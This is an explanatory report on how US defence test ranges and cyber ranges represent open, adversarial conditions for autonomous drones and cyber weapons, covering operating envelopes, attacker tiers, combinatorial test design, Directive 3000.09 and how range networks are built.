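# Test ranges for autonomous systems and cyber weapons: how to represent open, adversarial conditions

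## What test ranges are, and why open, hostile conditions are hard to reproduce

A test range is a controlled, instrumented place, physical or digital, where people try out a system before using it for real. It may be a stretch of desert, a patch of sea with radars along the coast, or a cyber range, an isolated computer network built to resemble real ones, where teams can run attacks and defences safely. The US Department of Defense has more than 500 test and training ranges, 23 of them major facilities, according to the National Academies study *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021).

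Autonomous systems and cyber weapons are harder to test on ranges than most other technologies. An autonomous system chooses its own actions to carry out a task, without continuous human control. A cyber weapon is software or a technique built to damage, disrupt or take over someone else's computer systems. Both have to work in surroundings that nobody has fully described, against people who change their behaviour once they have seen these systems or weapons used.

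A range lets its users set the test conditions, such as where the target stands, how it moves and when the interference starts, and repeat them the next day. Instruments record what happens. In American missile tests, two ageing ships, the Pacific Tracker and the Pacific Collector, receive the data that a missile transmits in flight and can end the flight if something goes wrong. A range also has to protect bystanders, which makes tests less realistic. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives two examples from the US Navy. The Navy normally sets an unarmed torpedo to pass safely above or below the target submarine, so nobody sees the final approach to the hull. Safety rules also forbid testers to fly target missiles close to a crewed ship or straight at it, so the Navy has used an old, remotely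 controlled destroyer for such tests.

### The basic terms

Suppose a drone must find one particular vehicle in a town while an enemy jams its satellite navigation and its radio link. The drone is the system under test, and the streets, the vehicle, the jammer and the residents are its surroundings. Testers must decide where the system ends. At a January 2021 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Key Challenges for Effective Testing and Evaluation Across Department of Defense Ranges* (2021), Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued that testers should examine people and AI-enabled machines as one team. On that view, the drone's operator is part of the system under test. John Garstka, a Pentagon cyber official, argued for including still more. If an attacker could get into a weapon through a maintenance laptop, testers have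 to include the maintenance work as well.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check requirements. The drone's engineers might park a lorry in an empty field and measure the heights at which the camera recognises it. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users in realistic conditions, to learn whether it works in its mission. A platoon that received the drone last month might search a mock town for a vehicle whose crew is trying to stay hidden. The drone could pass every developmental test and still fail the operational one, for instance because the soldiers do not trust the marker on the screen.

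Fidelity is how closely one part of the range matches the real thing, and representativeness is how far results from the range hold for the conditions of use. A range can have one without the other. David Tremper, the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, told the 2021 workshop that American jamming ranges tend to lie in remote places where the radio spectrum is pristine. A jammer there may copy an enemy's exactly, but with so few other signals around, the results are a poor guide to a town full of phones and routers. Conversely, a plywood vehicle is a low-fidelity target, but it may give representative results if it has the right outline and heat and the drone's sensors use nothing else. The old testing rule "test as you fight" is about representativeness. The National Academies committee explained it as testing in an environment as close as possible to the one where the weapon will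 be used.

Testers also distinguish live, virtual and constructive testing. A live test uses real people and real equipment, such as the platoon flying its drone over the mock town. In a virtual test, the same soldiers sit at a simulator and steer a simulated drone through a simulated town. In a constructive test, the people and equipment are both simulated, and a computer can run the search thousands of times overnight. Many tests combine these types. DOT&E's annual report for 2023 described how testers fed simulated targets into live Patriot air-defence batteries, so that real crews fought a full-scale attack that could not have been staged with real targets. The Air Force and Navy do something similar with aircraft. Real pilots manoeuvre against each other and against real ground systems, while a computer calculates where the missiles would have gone and the range removes the losers from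 the fight in real time.

### A missile's conditions and a drone's

Test ranges developed around weapons like the guided missile, which are suited to range testing. Testers can specify the conditions that matter: launch height and speed, distance, the target's path, the weather and the decoys. They can then fire repeatedly, changing one condition at a time. The missile needs a flight corridor, an area where it can come down and a means of destroying it in the air. Such tests are expensive, and the available targets often move in simpler ways than real ones, but it is clear what would count as repeating a test.

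The drone in the town is given a task and decides for itself which street to search and when to give up. If a cloud crosses the sun during one run, the drone may take a different turn, and after that the run will have little in common with the one before. Devin Cate, the Air Force's director of test and evaluation, said at the 2021 workshop that AI and autonomous systems learn and change during testing, which makes it hard to characterise their performance repeatably. That applies to systems that keep learning in use. Developers can also freeze a drone's model before the trials so that it stays the same from run to run, but every later update in effect gives testers a new system.

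Scoring these systems is also harder than scoring a missile, which either hits or misses. Marc Bernstein, chief scientist of the Air Force's acquisition office, gave the example of the service's planned battle-management system, which would respond to a situation with several options, each with drawbacks. One of them might be a good option that no tester had thought of. Scoring the drone poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If it leaves the town, waits for the vehicle on the only road out and finds it there, testers have to decide whether it has passed a test of searching streets.

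The drone also has an opponent who studies it. Adversaries have always adjusted to the weapons they face, including missiles, but a system that picks its own actions gives them more to adjust to, because they can target patterns in its choices as well as its hardware.

### Three difficulties

Open, hostile conditions are hard to reproduce for at least three reasons, and more simulation is a good answer to only one of them. People who simply say that the real world is messy tend to propose more simulation as the only remedy.

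One difficulty is complexity, meaning that testers can list the conditions that matter but don't have time to try every combination. Suppose ten things might affect a drone: street layout, time of day, weather, type of vehicle, its paint, what stands next to it, traffic, flight height, and the jammer's position and power. If each has five settings, there are 5 to the tenth power, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At ten minutes a flight, a single drone would need about 186 years of continuous flying to test each one once. The Pentagon's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from USD(R&E), treats this as the defining feature of the field and says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. Simulation helps with this problem because computers can run virtual tests in parallel, and testers can use statistical methods to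 pick the few live flights that would teach them the most.

Unpredictable conditions are those nobody thought to put on the list. After a storm, townspeople stretch blue tarpaulins over their roofs and cars, and the drone, which has never encountered this, reports forty vehicles or none. Simulated runs will not reveal the problem if nobody put tarpaulins into the simulator. The National Academies committee, which was otherwise enthusiastic about simulation, noted that its limited ability to replicate real-world uncertainty might limit its use for AI systems. Unlisted conditions also cause problems for ordinary weapons. In 2008 the United States used a Standard Missile 3 to shoot down one of its own failed satellites, a job the missile was not designed for. But people knew about that task in advance and had six weeks to model it, gather sensors and connect ranges and laboratories, whereas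 the drone encounters the tarpaulins in mid-flight, with no time for such preparation. A system's own behaviour can also be unexpected. Pinelis spoke of emergent behaviour, actions that arise from the interaction of a system's components and that nobody could predict by examining each component separately.

Adversarial pressure means conditions that an opponent chooses because they make the system perform worse. Suppose a drone searching for a vehicle in a test town faces 100 equally likely situations and finds the vehicle in 99 of them. If the situations arise by chance, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If an enemy discovers the one situation in which it fails, perhaps a ladder laid across the bonnet, and can bring it about in a share *q* of all encounters, the success rate becomes (1 − *q*) × 0.99. With *q* at one half, the rate drops to about 50 per cent, and with *q* at one it is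 zero, although the drone has not changed. Real opponents seldom know that much or have such a free hand, so the actual rate will usually fall somewhere between 99 per cent and zero. It depends on the enemy's knowledge and means, which testers cannot learn by flying the drone more often.

Test ranges also lag behind real threats. Ed Greer, a former senior Pentagon testing official, told the 2021 workshop that a threat appears in a test an average of three to five years after intelligence on it is collected. A jammer crew in a war can change its methods much faster. Bernstein expected the other side to use AI as well, so testers would have to model AI fighting AI.

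Testers need more runs to encounter street scenes that are merely unlikely, and unscripted surroundings and time in the field to encounter ones that nobody imagined. For scenes that an enemy is looking for, they need someone on the range who is looking for them too.

### From the Second World War to the 2023 workshop

The American range system dates from the Second World War and the years after it, and its biggest updates came during the Cold War. For most of that time, operational testers tested weapons one at a time to see whether each worked as intended in conditions resembling combat. How well weapons worked together was seldom a major test requirement. Cyber ranges are much younger. By around 2009, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing the National Cyber Range, and the US Air Force had already held exercises on a cyber range earlier that decade.

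In 2020 DOT&E asked the National Academies whether the ranges were still physically and technically fit for their work. The committee visited seven of them, some only by video, and reported in 2021 that without urgent and substantial changes the consequences would be severe and recovery difficult. AI, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and directed energy were creating needs that the ranges had not been built to meet. For AI, the committee wanted not only equipment but also a new test science for systems that adapt to their environments and to the systems deployed against them.

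This evidence calls for some caution because many of the witnesses ran tests or ranges and would have gained from a larger budget. The study was also unclassified and left the question of how well ranges imitate enemy forces to a classified follow-up, so its material on adversaries comes largely from individual speakers' remarks. On AI, at least, others agreed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's call for "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation.

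A 2023 Pentagon workshop concluded that no national range was "ready or willing" to test full autonomous systems realistically. Readiness and willingness are separate obstacles, and officials and analysts have described both.

DOT&E wrote that testers can gain confidence in autonomous vessels only in surroundings that force the vessels to make many decisions. Live tests alone can hardly provide such surroundings, it said, because of safety constraints and the time the tests take, so it asked for a credible synthetic range to fill the gap. Readiness also depends on equipment and space, and ranges were short of jammers, realistic targets and airspace.

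Ranges' willingness to test autonomous weapons depends on risk and rules. A range officer can work out in advance where a missile might fall, but Conrad Grant, chief engineer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, asked the 2021 workshop how anyone would keep a range safe once AI controlled both the vehicle and its weapons. Some of the reluctance may come from rules written for crewed aircraft. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies, because losing a large uncrewed machine costs money and may cause a mission to fail but does not endanger lives in the same way.

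### What has changed since

Access has improved a good deal. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that in July 2025 most commercial firms could not reach test space with conditions like those in the field. That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the armed services 90 days to name at least three national ranges for drone training, including one with areas over water, according to DefenseScoop. By February 2026, the State of Michigan (2026) had announced that its centre at Camp Grayling, with nearly 200,000 acres, was one of them. CNHI, a newspaper group, noted that it was unclear whether the other two had been named. These ranges are mainly for training, and soldiers who practise with drones do not necessarily collect the data that testers need.

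In August 2026 the Army opened four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco to private companies, which need no government contract to apply, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). Companies had previously waited 12 to 18 months for a slot. ExecutiveGov's *Army Range Access Effort Draws More Than 120 Companies* reports that by November the average wait was 33 days and more than 120 companies had joined, although only 15 had finished their tests. In September the Army planned a week at Camp Grayling in which companies could fly against jamming of satellite navigation and data links, modelled on the war in Ukraine, and three more such events for 2027. The programme has since added two sites in Indiana, one with urban structures that testers can rearrange.

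The drone in the example could therefore now be tested under jamming in Michigan and, separately, in a town in Indiana, but published accounts do not describe a site that offers companies both together. Even jamming copied from this year's front line is a condition that someone has already listed. In the latest edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E still asks for test environments where several unmanned systems can operate together safely and where testers keep stand-ins for enemy systems up to date.

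The other services may follow the Army. In *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*, Seck (2026) quoted Brig. Gen. Mark Massaro, head of the Air Force Test Center, who was studying the Army's approach. He acknowledged its main drawback, which is that having more people and drones around a range makes it easier for an adversary to watch. This is a serious problem when testing a system whose opponent studies it.

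Meanwhile DOT&E, the office that judges the results, has shrunk. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in June 2026 that Hegseth had ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to shed every function the law did not require. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gave the audit's figures. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and by September 2025 it had 45. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had ended or merged. The office closed its directorate for emerging technologies but set up new units for cyber and space. GAO concluded that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it identified no case of this.

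## Deciding what the range must represent

A range cannot reproduce a whole war, so planners have to decide which parts to include. They usually state the mission first, then the decision the test should inform, the operating envelope, the threat and finally the measures. Each step narrows the next.

In the earlier example of a drone looking for one vehicle in a town, the mission is better stated as getting the vehicle's correct position to the platoon, under jamming, before the vehicle moves on. "Detect vehicles" would be a poor statement of the mission, because a drone could do that perfectly and still be useless to the platoon. Testing the full mission requires soldiers, a radio link, jamming and a time limit.

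What the range must represent depends on who will use the results. A platoon leader deciding whether to walk down a street needs to know how often the drone reports that a street is empty when it isn't. An official choosing between two drones only needs to know which is better, and a crude range may be enough for that, as long as it doesn't favour one of them. An engineer who wants to know why the drone turned left needs recordings of what it computed before the turn.

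The operating envelope is the declared set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the drone, it might run from dawn to dusk, in wind up to a stated speed, over streets of at least a stated width, against jammers up to a stated power. It must also specify which combinations are included, since a drone that copes with strong wind and with rain may not cope with both at once. The envelope can become very large. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions among the sources of variation, and puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations".

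### From the mission down, and from the instruments up

Planners can work out the measures from either end. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes both approaches and recommends using them together.

Top-down formulation starts by defining mission success. For the drone, planners might decide that the platoon must have the hidden vehicle's correct position within half an hour in eight searches out of ten. The share of searches that deliver the position in time is a measure of effectiveness, which shows how useful the system is to the people carrying out the mission. Beneath it are measures of performance, such as how long the drone takes to search a street or how often it recognises the vehicle in a single pass. At the bottom are the data that instruments can record: the time of each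 report, the drone's position, and the vehicle's true position. The range therefore has to track the vehicle as well as the drone, a requirement its builders might otherwise overlook.

Bottom-up formulation starts from data the instruments can already capture, such as camera frames, battery drain and lost radio packets. Engineers combine these into measures of performance, ask what the measures imply about the mission, and only then write scenarios that will produce the data. Hwang and Bush find that this approach suits developmental testing, where engineers want as much data as they can get. They find that the top-down approach suits operational testing because it stays closer to the users.

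Planners who work only from the top may arrive at a quantity that nobody can observe, such as whether the enemy noticed the drone. Those who work only from the bottom may collect thousands of numbers that no commander would act on.

Hwang and Bush also advise planners to let measures and pass marks change as a project matures, because a fixed mark tends to produce systems that just reach it. This is sound advice for research prototypes but riskier for a weapon with a production contract at stake, since a programme that can move the pass mark after seeing the results can pass any test. Writing down and dating the reason for each change before the next trial would remove most of that risk. Their advice as a whole comes from experience, including an exercise in the Pacific and a demonstration on a Pentagon cyber range, not from an experiment comparing ways of planning tests.

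### Secure against whom?

A drone's security, unlike its top speed, depends on who attacks it, with what skill, and what they are after. Hwang and Bush therefore treat capability and performance as properties of the system, but not security and risk. On their account, a test can show only whether a system is secure against a particular category of threat.

A drone's speed also depends on outside conditions, such as the wind, but testers can measure it in a few winds and estimate the rest. They can't estimate security this way because attackers, unlike the wind, look for the drone's weak points. Testing against a clumsy attacker reveals little about how the drone would fare against a skilled one, who will try something else entirely. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a property of a program without mentioning any attacker, for instance that it never writes outside its own memory. Such a proof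 rules out a whole class of attacks, but it doesn't protect against someone who bribes the technician holding the password.

A list of known weaknesses also can't replace a named threat. It leaves out how likely a given attacker is to exploit each weakness and what the attacker would gain, and it grows as people discover more. Hwang and Bush propose that planners first describe the attacker's abilities and goals, then put a value on the things the attacker might steal or damage, look for the weaknesses that matter to this attacker, and finally estimate probabilities and losses.

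If the threat is an employee who copies secret files, for example, planners rank the files by importance to the mission. Testers can then record how many times the employee opens a forbidden directory, how long it takes to get in, how reliably the alarm goes off, and the total value of the files that leave the network. These measures would be of little use if the threat were a foreign state trying to shut the network down.

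Estimating probabilities is the weakest step. Hwang and Bush suggest modelling the frequency of attacks with a Poisson distribution fitted to field data, which assumes that attacks arrive independently and at a steady average rate. That assumption may suit the constant background of nuisance attacks, but it does not hold for a state that saves its best attack for the start of a war.

The same reasoning applies to a cyber weapon, except that the adversary is defending. Whether the weapon works depends on the target's software and the people defending it, so a claim that it works needs a named target and defender.

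### Six tiers of attacker

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (Defense Science Board, January 2013) ranks attackers by skill and resources, and planners who need to name a threat can start from its scale. The board is a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

| Tier | Who they are | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Amateurs, often called "script kiddies" | Use attack programs that other people wrote |
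| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III | Skilled thieves of personal and corporate data | Find and use unknown flaws, and hide deep in a system |
| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams | Do the same on a larger scale |
| V | States | Create flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | States using all their military and intelligence means | Combine hacking with spies, bribery and physical access, in many operations at once |

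The most important difference between the tiers is whether attackers use known flaws (Tiers I and II), find new ones (III and IV) or plant them (V and VI), because this changes what a range has to contain. A Tier I attack needs little more than a network and some downloaded programs. To represent Tier IV, a range needs skilled attackers with time to study the system. Hwang and Bush contrast experienced testers who study a system for months beforehand with junior engineers who first see it when the test starts.

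Tier V is a different problem because an adversary may have compromised the equipment before it reaches the range. The Board's example is a Soviet operation against American diplomats. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM electric typewriters with a secretly altered metal bar ended up in the US Embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Testing how well the typewriters typed would not have revealed the alteration. The Americans looked for the devices only after an allied service tipped them off, and even then about 25 engineers from the National Security Agency worked six days a week and used X-rays to find them.

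A tier is better understood as what an attacker had the means to do at a certain date than as a description of how that attacker behaves. High-tier attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to keep their best tools secret, so a test against Tier VI has to include Tier I techniques. The boundaries between tiers also move. The Board noted that amateurs could use sophisticated tools once others had exposed them, and that attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000.

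The Board's own evidence suggests that testing should start at the bottom of the threat scale. In exercises, the teams playing the attacker invariably got into Pentagon networks with Tier I and II methods, and they typically caused so much disruption that organisers had to restart without the intrusion. A network that can be breached with a downloaded program doesn't need testing against spies yet. At the top of the scale, the Board thought it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every military system, and it warned that tests can demonstrate a weakness but never prove that a system is secure.

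### Sorting the threats on paper

Even after planners have named an attacker, they usually have far more possible attacks to consider than they have time to test on the range. One way to choose among them is a cyber table-top exercise, a wargame played around a table before anyone touches the system. In a presentation, Peter Christensen, the director of the National Cyber Range, called it low in technology and cost but "intellectually intensive" (National Cyber Range, 2016). The players explore how cyber attacks would affect a mission, then sort the threats into those that testers must try because they pose a high risk to the mission, those that need detailed analysis, and those whose risk doesn't justify testing.

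For the drone, players might choose to test false navigation signals, since these could send it to the wrong street. They might need to analyze the threat of an infected maintenance laptop first, to find out who can connect a laptop to the drone and what it can change. They could probably ignore theft of the drone's paint specification, unless the paint hides the drone from radar.

According to Christensen, the US Navy first tested Triton, a large surveillance drone, at the National Cyber Range while the team responsible for the P-8A patrol aircraft watched. They learned that working out the cyber security requirements was complicated, and the test raised more questions than it answered. The Navy then held a table-top exercise for Triton, the P-8A and a related programme called TacMobile, to connect possible attacks with their effects on missions. It followed this with more range tests for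 each programme and a combined test of the whole family, with another table-top to help set the requirements.

Christensen's slides give the order of events but no results, such as the number of threats in each group or any attack that players dismissed and testers later found to be serious. He also ran the range that would receive the extra work. The method makes sense as a way to save range time, but how well it sorts threats is still unknown. Players can only sort attacks that occur to them, so a programme would be wise to spend a little of its range time on the group it decided not to test.

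### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version January 2023), limits American planners' choice of test conditions for weapons that select their own targets. It requires enough testing to give confidence that such weapons will work as expected in realistic surroundings and against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials review a weapon under the directive before formal development and again before troops receive it.

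The detailed testing rules, reprinted in the Department of Defense's guidebook, call for realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and for repeated cyber testing. If later changes give the weapon a new operating state, testers must examine its behaviour in that state. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, so that the weapon continues to avoid unintended attacks and resist interference.

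These rules make the threat and the envelope matters of policy, and they imply that an envelope can expire. They don't define how much realism is enough or how much an opponent must be able to adapt, so programmes and reviewers have to decide case by case. Several of the rules also depend on direction from DOT&E, which now has far fewer staff.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The memorandum cited the rapid development of AI and respect for the chain of command as reasons, but the order for the update did not mention test conditions. The deadline passed in September. News outlets do not seem to have reported a new text by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

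### Fifteen flights out of 59,049

Suppose planners settle on the drone's ten factors, from street layout to jammer power, and limit each to three settings. That leaves 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. At ten sorties a day, a team would need about 16 years to fly them all once. With twenty factors, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

Planners can save nearly all of this time by testing every pair of settings, such as fog with heavy traffic or a strong jammer with a low flight, in at least one flight instead of testing every combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of settings, for a total of 405. Each flight covers 45 of these, so at least nine flights are needed. Fifteen are enough, and they take a day and a half of flying.

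A test designer can construct the plan by hand. The designer numbers each factor's settings 1 to 3 and sorts the ten factors into four groups of two or three.

- In nine of the flights, all the factors in a group take the same number, so the groups behave like four single factors. A standard nine-run design, based on Latin squares, brings every number in one group together with every number in each of the others. This covers all pairs of factors from different groups, as well as the pairs with equal numbers inside a group.
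- The other six flights supply the unequal pairs inside the groups. Each flight uses one of the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3, and the members of every group take their numbers in that order. A group of two uses only the first two numbers.

If one setting, or two settings together, reliably make the drone fail, it will fail in at least one of the fifteen flights. If failures happen only some of the time, testers need repeat flights, and working out how many is a separate statistical problem.

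The small set misses many failures that need three conditions at once. There are 3,240 possible triples of settings, and fifteen flights can cover at most 1,800 of them. Suppose the drone fails whenever a strong jammer is close by at dusk. That is one of 27 combinations of jammer power, jammer position and time of day, and the fifteen flights may not include it. An enemy who discovers this weakness can choose the jammer's power and position and attack at dusk.

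The plan also leaves out the order of events. It gives the jammer one power setting for the whole flight, but a real crew switches it on and off. With three power levels and five two-minute stretches in a ten-minute flight, jammer power alone has 243 possible sequences. The drone might fly well without jamming, and well on its camera under constant jamming, yet lose its way when the satellite signal returns and conflicts with its own position estimate.

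Varying the ten factors will not cover a factor left off the list, such as the blue tarpaulins after a storm. The plan also fixes the conditions before take-off, but an opponent may move the vehicle after watching the drone's first turn. To represent such reactions, a range needs a red team, meaning people or programs that play the attacker and may change tactics during the test.

### Vague requirements and convenient envelopes

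Planning often goes wrong before anyone counts combinations. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. They write that the arm shall not touch objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is itself an object. They may then list the objects to avoid, but the list can't include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or they may delete the difficult requirements as untestable and keep only a general aim, which is too vague for the designer to work from or the tester to measure.

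The Department attributes part of the problem to planners' habit of leaving many assumptions unwritten because they rely on human crews to infer them. A pilot searching a street knows without being told not to hover outside a hospital window for twenty minutes. Testers can check whether an autonomous system avoids this only if someone has written the requirement down.

According to the Department's advice, a usable requirement specifies which decisions the system must make, what it needs to know to make them, how to judge whether a decision was good, and under what conditions the requirement applies. "The drone shall search efficiently" specifies none of these. Planners could instead require that, when the radio link has been down for a minute, the drone use its battery level and distance from base to choose between continuing the search and flying home, in any wind within its operating limits.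 Testers could cut the link at different distances and check each choice against the remaining charge.

An envelope can also be clear but wrong because planners drew it to fit the range they had. If the nearest range is a desert with an empty radio spectrum, they may be tempted to define the drone's envelope as open ground without interference. The drone will then pass a properly run test that doesn't represent its planned mission. Schedules and budgets encourage this, and the final report may not reveal the problem, because it will list a result for every condition in the envelope. Reviewers can catch it by comparing the envelope with the mission statement before they look at any results.

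Testers can legitimately narrow an envelope. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes limited mission envelopes as one of the few claims that testers of such systems might still be able to support. But the limit has to apply to the users as well as the testers. If commanders may send the drone into a jammed town, then jammed towns belong in its envelope, whatever the range can provide. If the range's planners can only test the jamming and the streets at separate sites, they have to record that nobody has tested the two together.

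## Building a cyber range

A table-top exercise may not settle whether an attacker could take over a drone through an infected maintenance laptop. To find out, testers need a network on which they can infect a laptop and watch what follows. Testing on the unit's own network might disrupt operations and expose the methods of the attackers and defenders, both of which the National Cyber Range (2017) gives as reasons for using a range. A cyber range avoids both dangers and still lets testers use real software.

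### The National Cyber Range

When DARPA developed the National Cyber Range, it set out to solve what the range's staff call four hard problems: running tests at different levels of secrecy side by side, emulating complicated networks quickly, automating most of the work, and sanitising the equipment afterwards by returning every machine to a known clean state. These problems are connected. If staff can't reliably wipe a computer after a Top Secret test, they can't use it for an unclassified one, so each level of secrecy needs its own equipment. If they also build every network by hand, most of that equipment sits idle during setup.

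During trial operations, Pentagon organisations ran seven large experiments on the range, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In October 2012 DARPA handed it over to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The range's deputy director, Robert Tamburello, reported in *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range* (2015) that it could run four events at once and emulate up to about 40,000 nodes (computers, routers and other connected devices), and that automation had cut timelines from weeks or months to hours or days.

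Those are the range's own figures, and 40,000 is the maximum, not a typical size. Automation also does little to shorten the meetings in which customers and staff agree on what to build. Large events still take a lot of human work. Planning a two-week National Guard exercise with more than 1,000 participants took over a year, and 300 people provided support, according to the U.S. Army's *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (2026).

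Demand for the range rose quickly, from one event in the 2011 fiscal year to eight in 2013 and 58 in 2016, according to *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories by Urias, Stout and colleagues.

### Drawing, deploying and checking the network

Engineers first specify the network they want to build. For the laptop test, it might contain the laptop, the ground station that controls the drone, the unit's mail and file servers, fifty office computers, the manufacturer's update server and a small imitation internet for the attacker to work from. Each entry needs exact software versions, addresses, accounts and firewall rules, since an attack that works on one version of a program may fail on another.

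The range's builders then choose how to represent each machine. Emulation runs the real software on stand-in hardware, usually virtual machines, which are programs that behave like complete computers. One server can host dozens of them. Simulation replaces the machine with a model that calculates its behaviour, such as how many messages a mail server can handle before a queue forms.

The choice between emulation and simulation matters for security tests because an emulated mail server has the flaws of the real program, including undiscovered ones that an attacker may find during the test, while a simulated server has only the flaws its programmers gave it. Urias and colleagues warn that simulation programs sometimes have bugs of their own and typically don't represent a system accurately. Simulation is still useful for studying quantities, such as how much a flood of hostile traffic would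 slow a network.

Emulation takes a lot of hardware. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner et al., 2025) reports that the Pentagon's Persistent Cyber Training Environment gives a standard workstation 4 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, 40,000 workstations would need 160 terabytes, which would fill 625 servers with 256 gigabytes each.

Range builders can save much of this by adjusting the fidelity of each part. In the laptop test, the laptop and the ground station need exactly the software soldiers use, but the office computers can be simpler. The update server could be a small program that always returns "no update", unless the threat includes tampering with updates, in which case it needs the real software too. Hwang and Bush found in 2015 that ranges tended to build everything to the standard of the most demanding part, which made them slow and expensive.

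Some equipment doesn't use internet protocols. The parts of an aircraft, for example, exchange data over special wiring with its own rules. The National Cyber Range worked with the Navy's aviation engineers on emulating two common types of this wiring, partly because some tests are too dangerous to run on an aircraft in flight. Builders can also use real equipment throughout. Jacobs's *The FBI built a fake town in Alabama* describes a site of about 22,000 square feet with a hospital, a petrol station and furnished homes, all connected to each other but cut off from the outside world. Trainees there can follow an attack from a household device into a larger network. Such a town is realistic, but its owners can't make it represent a different target, such as a warship, by loading another file.

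Once the network is drawn, software can build most of it. Urias and colleagues describe how the National Cyber Range uses one set of tools to take machines from a common pool and connect them, and another to install and configure the software. Engineers can save the specification and rebuild the same network months later.

Range builders still have to check what the tools have built. Hwang and Bush recommend smoke tests, short trials that show whether the range and the system under test work together. Automatic checks can also compare every machine's software versions, accounts, running services and clock with the specification. Checking that forbidden connections fail is just as important. If the firewall between the office computers and the ground station is missing, the attack will be too easy. If a switch is dead, the attack will fail because of a fault in the range, and the defenders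 will wrongly get the credit.

### Signs of a bad build

Urias and colleagues saw a failure similar to the dead switch. In one event, many virtual devices couldn't reach the rest of the network because of a fault in the range's own switches. The devices worked once staff moved them all onto one physical server. Nobody had properly tested the connections between the servers beforehand.

Most of the other examples involve people failing to share information. Several organisations would each supply a section of the network but not the passwords for their routers. Names on the network map didn't match the names of the machines. Staff changed settings without recording the changes, so the range network no longer matched the copies its contributors had sent, and technicians had to reload the machines several times. One event relied on a single person to put all the sections together, and everybody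 waited for that person's answers.

Isolation caused trouble too. One device needed a licence that its owner could activate only online, which is impossible on a range with no internet connection. On another closed network, staff carried files in on discs and lost many hours to failing DVD drives. In a third case, more than 20 people shared one Windows machine for remote access, and users had to end disconnected colleagues' sessions to free enough memory to work.

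These are anecdotes from the researchers' own trials, so they don't show how common each fault is, but they suggest what to look for on a first visit to a range. If its staff can't produce a current network map, a log of changes and a list of who holds which password, the network itself probably has worse problems.

### Background traffic and simulated users

A newly built network carries almost no traffic, so a defender would easily notice an attacker's first message. Testers therefore add data generators, which are programs that produce input for the system under test or traffic for the network around it. Hwang and Bush distinguish four kinds.

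| Generator | What it does | Realism | Responsiveness | Complexity | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Gives a fixed answer to any request | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fuzzer | Sends many random variations of correctly formatted input | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Simulator | Produces behaviour from a model of users, programs or a battle | High | High | High | Low |
| Replayer | Plays back recorded traffic | High | Low | Low | High |

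Stubs help developers connect one unfinished program to another. The "no update" server is a stub. Fuzzers are good at finding rare inputs that crash a program, but they send mostly nonsense, so their output makes poor background traffic. Simulators are the natural choice for exercises, but they take the most work to build because somebody has to understand every participant well enough to model them. Their high rating also assumes that experts have checked the model. A script that opens the same web page every five minutes is a poor simulator. On a range that uses such scripts, a detection program that flags any irregular activity would catch every attacker, but it would overwhelm the staff of a real office with false alarms.

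Replayed traffic preserves the details of real network use, including odd pauses and misspelt addresses, but it can't respond to what happens in the range. When two computers open a connection, each picks a random starting number for counting the data it sends, and the other has to acknowledge those numbers. A recorded client acknowledges the numbers from the original connection, so a live server, which has picked different ones, rejects the reply. Replay programs can correct the numbers but usually not the content, since encrypted connections use fresh keys each time and log-in codes expire. The people whose activity was recorded can't react either. If a defender cuts off an infected office computer at 10:05, the replay still sends that computer's traffic at 10:06.

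None of this affects a device that only monitors traffic, such as an intrusion detector, because it receives the same traffic it would have received on the original network. Hwang and Bush recommend replay for testing such devices and for providing data from which engineers can build better simulators.

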